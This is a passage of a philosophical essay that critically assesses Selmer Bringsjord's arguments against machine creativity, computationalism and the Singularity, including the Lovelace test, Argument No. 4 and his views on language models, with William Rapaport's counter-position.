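Bringsjord was speaking from experience, since he and his colleagues had spent seven years and about $750,000 on a project whose latest product, Brutus.1, wrote very short stories about betrayal. They had given the program a formal definition of betrayal and a stock of facts about university life, but it still couldn't play the story game. For example, one of Bringsjord's sample openings has a man called Gregor waking up with a hard shell and a tentacle, and Brutus.1 had no facts about insect anatomy to draw on.

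Bringsjord planned three more years of work. Because he was using the most advanced methods available, he expected the project to justify ruling out creative, conscious machines. This is close to Newcomb's mistake. If the best methods of 1998 failed, that shows only that the problem was too hard for them.

Later programs such as large language models, the kind behind ChatGPT, learn to predict what comes next from an enormous amount of text, without being given a definition of betrayal. They can continue Gregor's story in seconds. A good judge might not mistake the result for John Updike's work, so Bringsjord may still be right about the very best writers. But his claim that engineers wouldn't know where to begin with a novel no longer holds.

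Bringsjord took his idea of creativity from Ada Lovelace, who wrote about Charles Babbage's planned computing machine in the nineteenth century. She argued that computers originate nothing and do only what we order them to. In 2001 Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci turned her objection into a replacement for the Turing test. A program passes the Lovelace test if it produces something its designers can't explain, even though they know how they built the program. It must do so by a process it can repeat, which rules out hardware faults.

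A program does not pass the test just by surprising its makers. The engineer Robert Marks points out in a book excerpt on Mind Matters, a website that promotes human exceptionalism, that programs often produce results their makers did not expect but can explain afterwards. Brutus.1 would fail because its makers could trace its stories back to the definition they had given it.

Language models make the test hard to apply. Their designers can describe the general method, but they usually can't say why a model chose one plot over another, because the choice depends on billions of numbers that nobody set by hand. The models pass if that counts as being unable to explain the story, but so would any program too complicated for its author to understand. If a complete record of the calculation counts as an explanation, no ordinary computer can pass, since someone could always produce the record.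 Neither version measures creativity. A poet would be no less creative if neuroscientists could explain every step by which she wrote a poem.

### Robots and Argument No. 4

In "Ethical Robots: The Future Can Heed Us" (2008), Bringsjord replied to the computer scientist Bill Joy, who had warned in Wired in 2000 that the future might not need people. Joy had quoted a passage by Ted Kaczynski, the American terrorist known as the Unabomber, about a world in which machines do everything better than people. Kaczynski argued that either people would let the machines make all the decisions, and come to depend on them so heavily that switching them off would be suicide, or a small elite would keep control and no longer need anyone else.

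Bringsjord called this reasoning fallacious. He also objected to what he saw as Joy's very big assumption that a person is software that could move to a new body. He thought we should fear "what some of us may do with robots" rather than the robots.

Bringsjord was right that Joy's hopes and fears about moving people into machines depend on a disputed theory of the mind, but the worry about dependence on machines doesn't require that theory. A city could come to rely on a system that ran its water and power, and be unable to switch it off, even if the system had no inner life. The worry about an elite concerns what some people may do with robots, so Bringsjord partly agrees with the Unabomber's passage on that point.

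In a footnote to the same paper, Bringsjord offered a new argument against computationalism, which he labelled "Argument No. 4" and said his case against Joy did not need:

1. If computationalism is true, a concerted worldwide effort to build machines with human cognitive power, begun in 1950, will succeed after n years.
2. After n years, it has not succeeded.
3. So computationalism is false.

Bringsjord asked strong believers in computationalism how many years of failure would make them doubt it, and none gave him a number. He thought 50 years was enough, especially as no machine could yet converse "at the level of a sharp toddler".

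They should have had some answer, but Bringsjord went too far in saying that there must be some n for which the argument is sound. A sound argument has a true conclusion, so this assumes that computationalism is false. If computationalism is true, no value of n makes the argument sound. If the effort succeeds within n years, the second premise is false. If it takes longer, the first premise is false. The first premise is also false if the effort never succeeds, which may happen because a brain could be a computer too complicated for anyone to copy.

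Chess shows the risk of choosing n out of impatience. According to Boston Review's *Knowledge Collapse*, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted in the late 1950s that computers would match people at chess, mathematics, music and psychotherapy within ten years. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, year 47 of Bringsjord's count, so setting n at 50 allows only three more years for everything else people can do. With n set at 40, an argument of the same form would have led to the false conclusion that no computation can play chess as well as a person, even though an algorithm for perfect chess already existed.

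A weaker version of the argument is reasonable. A long failure is some evidence against computationalism, and how much depends on how soon you expected success. Suppose you start out 50% confident in computationalism and certain that the effort will fail if it is false. If you gave the effort only a 20% chance of succeeding within 50 years even if computationalism were true, failure should lower your confidence to about 44%. If you were as optimistic as Simon and put that chance at 90%, failure should lower your confidence to about 9%. Bringsjord's argument is therefore a good one against Simon's timetable, but much weaker against computationalism.

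His evidence is also hard to reconcile with his prediction that machines would pass ever stronger versions of the Turing test. If he expected machines to converse well even though computationalism was false, their failure to do so by 2008 could hardly count against computationalism.

By 2026 the comparison with a toddler was long out of date. Even Mind Matters' *No, Large Reasoning Models Do Not Reason* (2025) grants that language models are "astonishingly good at mimicking human conversations". In mathematics they have gone well beyond imitation. In May 2026 an OpenAI model found a counterexample to a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946, according to Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence* (2026).

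The conjecture is about how many pairs of points, out of a large number on a flat surface, can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid with neighbours one unit apart gives nearly two such pairs for every point. Erdős knew of arrangements that do a little better, and guessed that none could do much better. The model disproved the conjecture, which human mathematicians had failed to settle for 80 years.

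Part of the second premise survives if "human cognitive power" means everything that people can do. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) surveys how models with impressive results still go wrong, sometimes on problems that look simple. But in 18 years machines have gone from doing worse than toddlers to disproving a conjecture of Erdős, so their remaining failures are weak evidence that something in human thought is beyond computation.

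Complete success wouldn't prove computationalism either, because machines might do the same work in a different way. Larry Taylor, an AI researcher, made a similar point the day after Deep Blue's victory, when some people were saying that Deep Blue was not AI because it didn't play as people do. He replied that this was like denying that the Wright brothers had achieved artificial flight because their aeroplane wasn't much like a bird. His reply appears in Taylor and Bringsjord's *Deep Blue, human intelligence and AI* (1997), a pair of posts to an academic mailing list. Bringsjord's post only announced his own paper on the match.

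### Belief in the Singularity

Bringsjord used the toddler again a few years later, against believers in the Singularity, the idea that machines will soon far surpass human intelligence. In *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, Bringsjord and Bringsjord (2011) classed this idea with religious claims about momentous things that nobody has seen. They described three possible attitudes to such claims. A rationalist wants a proof or strong argument, an empiricist wants direct observation, and a fideist believes without evidence or against it. They found no good argument for the Singularity, and thought observation counted against it because a sharp toddler "makes a mockery" of any machine that tries to converse. They therefore concluded that believers were fideists.

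The tone is as rude as in the 1997 article, but the conclusion is more modest. Bringsjord had called strong AI silly and assumed that it was false. In the full chapter, published in 2012 with Bello as a third author, they said that the Singularity might happen but that people were not yet justified in believing it would. The two targets also differ, because a machine could outperform everyone at everything without having a mind. A believer in weak AI could therefore accept the Singularity without contradiction.

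The chapter's reply to the philosopher David Chalmers uses hypercomputation better than the modal argument does. Chalmers had argued from the premise that human-level AI will eventually exist unless something prevents it. Bringsjord and his co-authors replied that this premise isn't certain, because minds might hypercompute, in which case ordinary computers would never reach the human level. They needed only the possibility of hypercomputation, because they were only trying to show that the premise could be false.

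But almost no forecast is certain. Vernor Vinge, the science fiction writer who had popularised the Singularity, answered in the same volume that pure rationalism is of little use outside mathematics, and that sensible planners consider several scenarios and watch for signs of each. Another commentator, Michael Anissimov, objected that decades of cognitive science had given no reason to think that brains hypercompute.

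Vinge had the stronger argument in this exchange. Nobody has observed tomorrow's rain or proved that it will fall, but taking an umbrella because the sky is black isn't fideism. The authors counted the toddler as a sign that the Singularity was not coming. By the same standard, the progress since then must count as a sign in its favour, though not as proof.

### What Bringsjord says about language models

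By 2023 Bringsjord was demanding that machines reason validly, meaning that their conclusions must be true if their premises are. In *Identifying & Rectifying Defective and Deceptive “Reasoning” from LLMs*, Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2023) told an audience at an American intelligence research agency that "LLMs of today can't reason validly". They argued that this made the models dangerous assistants for intelligence analysts, who need valid reasoning. They called the failures "totally predictable" from known theorems, and offered their patented logic software to correct or reject a model's output. In their worked example, an analyst must determine whether a forbidden machine with two parts is present in a region with two ports.

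His former co-author Arkoudas had reached a similar verdict that summer in *GPT-4 Can't Reason* (2023). He examined the performance of OpenAI's GPT-4 on 21 reasoning problems and was highly sceptical that it could reason at all, though he found it much better than its predecessor.

This has not held up as a claim about what language models can ever do, because a model that refutes a mathematical conjecture has to reason validly at least some of the time. Bringsjord and his colleagues were careful, though, to limit their claim with the words "of today". It has held up better as advice to intelligence analysts. Song and colleagues found that failures persist even where a task seems easy, and an analyst who can't tell a good answer from a bad one needs some way to check, which is useful for human reasoning too.

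Bringsjord's other recent argument does not depend on how well the models perform. It builds on an argument by the philosopher James Ross, who taught him at the University of Pennsylvania. Ross argued that formal thinking has a definite meaning and no physical process does, so formal thinking is not physical. A triangle on a blackboard, for instance, could stand for triangles in general, red triangles or a pop group called Triangle, and nothing about the chalk marks determines which.

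In Mind Matters' *Exploring the Mind-Brain Relationship and Challenging Materialism* (2025), Bringsjord extends this from thinking to the thinker. He suggests asking a child where the number four is. She might point to four apples or to the numeral in her book, but you could write the same number as four strokes, so neither is the number itself. He infers that numbers are not physical, and that a being who understands them can't be purely physical either.

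Even if numbers are not physical, the last step doesn't follow. An astronomer can understand black holes without being one, and four apples are still four though they are entirely physical. Ross's version is harder to answer, but it relies on our knowing that our own thoughts have a definite meaning that no brain process could give them. Everything a mathematician says or writes is physical, so an observer could raise the same doubts about what she means. She may be sure that she means triangles in general, but being sure doesn't show whether her thinking is physical.

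This probably isn't a large change from 1997, even though Bringsjord and Zenzen assumed then that persons are physical. In the podcast Bringsjord says he could never accept his teachers' willingness to consider that a person might be a physical thing, so the assumption in the irreversibility paper was most likely a concession to his opponents.

Bringsjord still accepts Searle's Chinese room argument. Mind Matters' *How Studying AI Helped a Prof See Why the Mind is Non-Physical* (2025) reports his view that it applies equally to GPT-4, and that a model can define a triangle without understanding triangularity. In another conversation, which the site re-aired in March 2026 as *Why Logic and Cognition Set Us Apart from Machines*, he proposes measuring "cognitive consciousness" by how well an agent handles logic and layered beliefs, such as a belief about what someone else believes. He still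 denies that machines have the felt kind of consciousness. Both recordings seem to date from 2024, so we can't learn from them what he thinks of the mathematics of 2026.

In these conversations he relies less on predictions of what machines will fail to do. In 1998 he named a game he expected computers to lose, and in 2008 he cited computers' conversation as evidence. Now, even if a machine proved every theorem it was given, he could still say that it understood none of them. This makes his position much harder to refute, but it also means that nothing we could observe would depend on whether he is right.

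Bringsjord has a point, though, that such successes leave open whether machines have minds. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, known as Blockhead, that stored a good reply to anything a judge might ask. Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner discuss it in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024). Stored answers can't explain the Erdős result, since nobody could have stored an answer that nobody knew, but a cleverer mindless search might. Deep Blue also found moves that its makers hadn't thought of, and a counterexample is correct whether or not its finder understood it.

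Asking a machine whether it is conscious doesn't help either. Scientific American's *If a Chatbot Tells You It Is Conscious, Should You Believe It?* reports that dozens of ChatGPT users wrote to its author early in 2025 because the chatbot was claiming to be "waking up". A program that has learned from what people write could produce that claim with or without an inner life. In *AI and Consciousness*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel concludes that conscious AI in the near future may be impossible, but not obviously so. He points out that Stanislas Dehaene, a leading scientist of consciousness, argued in 2017 that a few straightforward changes could make self-driving cars conscious.

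### Rapaport's side of the debate

Rapaport made the opposing case in his 2022 draft for a book in which he and Bringsjord were to debate. He defines AI as the study of how far cognition is computable. He argues that showing some part of cognition is not computable requires a logical or mathematical proof, like Turing's proof about the halting problem. Since no such proof has won general acceptance, he says, there is no known logical reason to think that AI won't eventually match human intelligence.

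On this view, Argument No. 4 relies on the wrong kind of evidence. Decades of failure might show that a problem is hard or that researchers lack money, but they can't show that no algorithm exists. The modal argument, whatever its faults, is at least the kind of argument that could show this.

Rapaport's standard favours his own side a little too much. The lack of a proof that something is impossible doesn't show that it is possible, and he sensibly claims only that intelligence is "probably" computable. He also treats consciousness, the felt quality of experience and mathematical intuition as possible obstacles, and Bringsjord expects machines to fail in much the same areas.

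Bringsjord and Rapaport differ most over whether a computer that imitates thinking is thinking. Rapaport's example is a program that composes in the style of Bach. He says it really composes, because it produces real music, whether good or bad. A simulated storm, however, gets no one wet. If understanding is like composing, a machine that does everything an understanding person does also understands, but Bringsjord thinks understanding is more like the storm, so a machine could simulate it without understanding anything.
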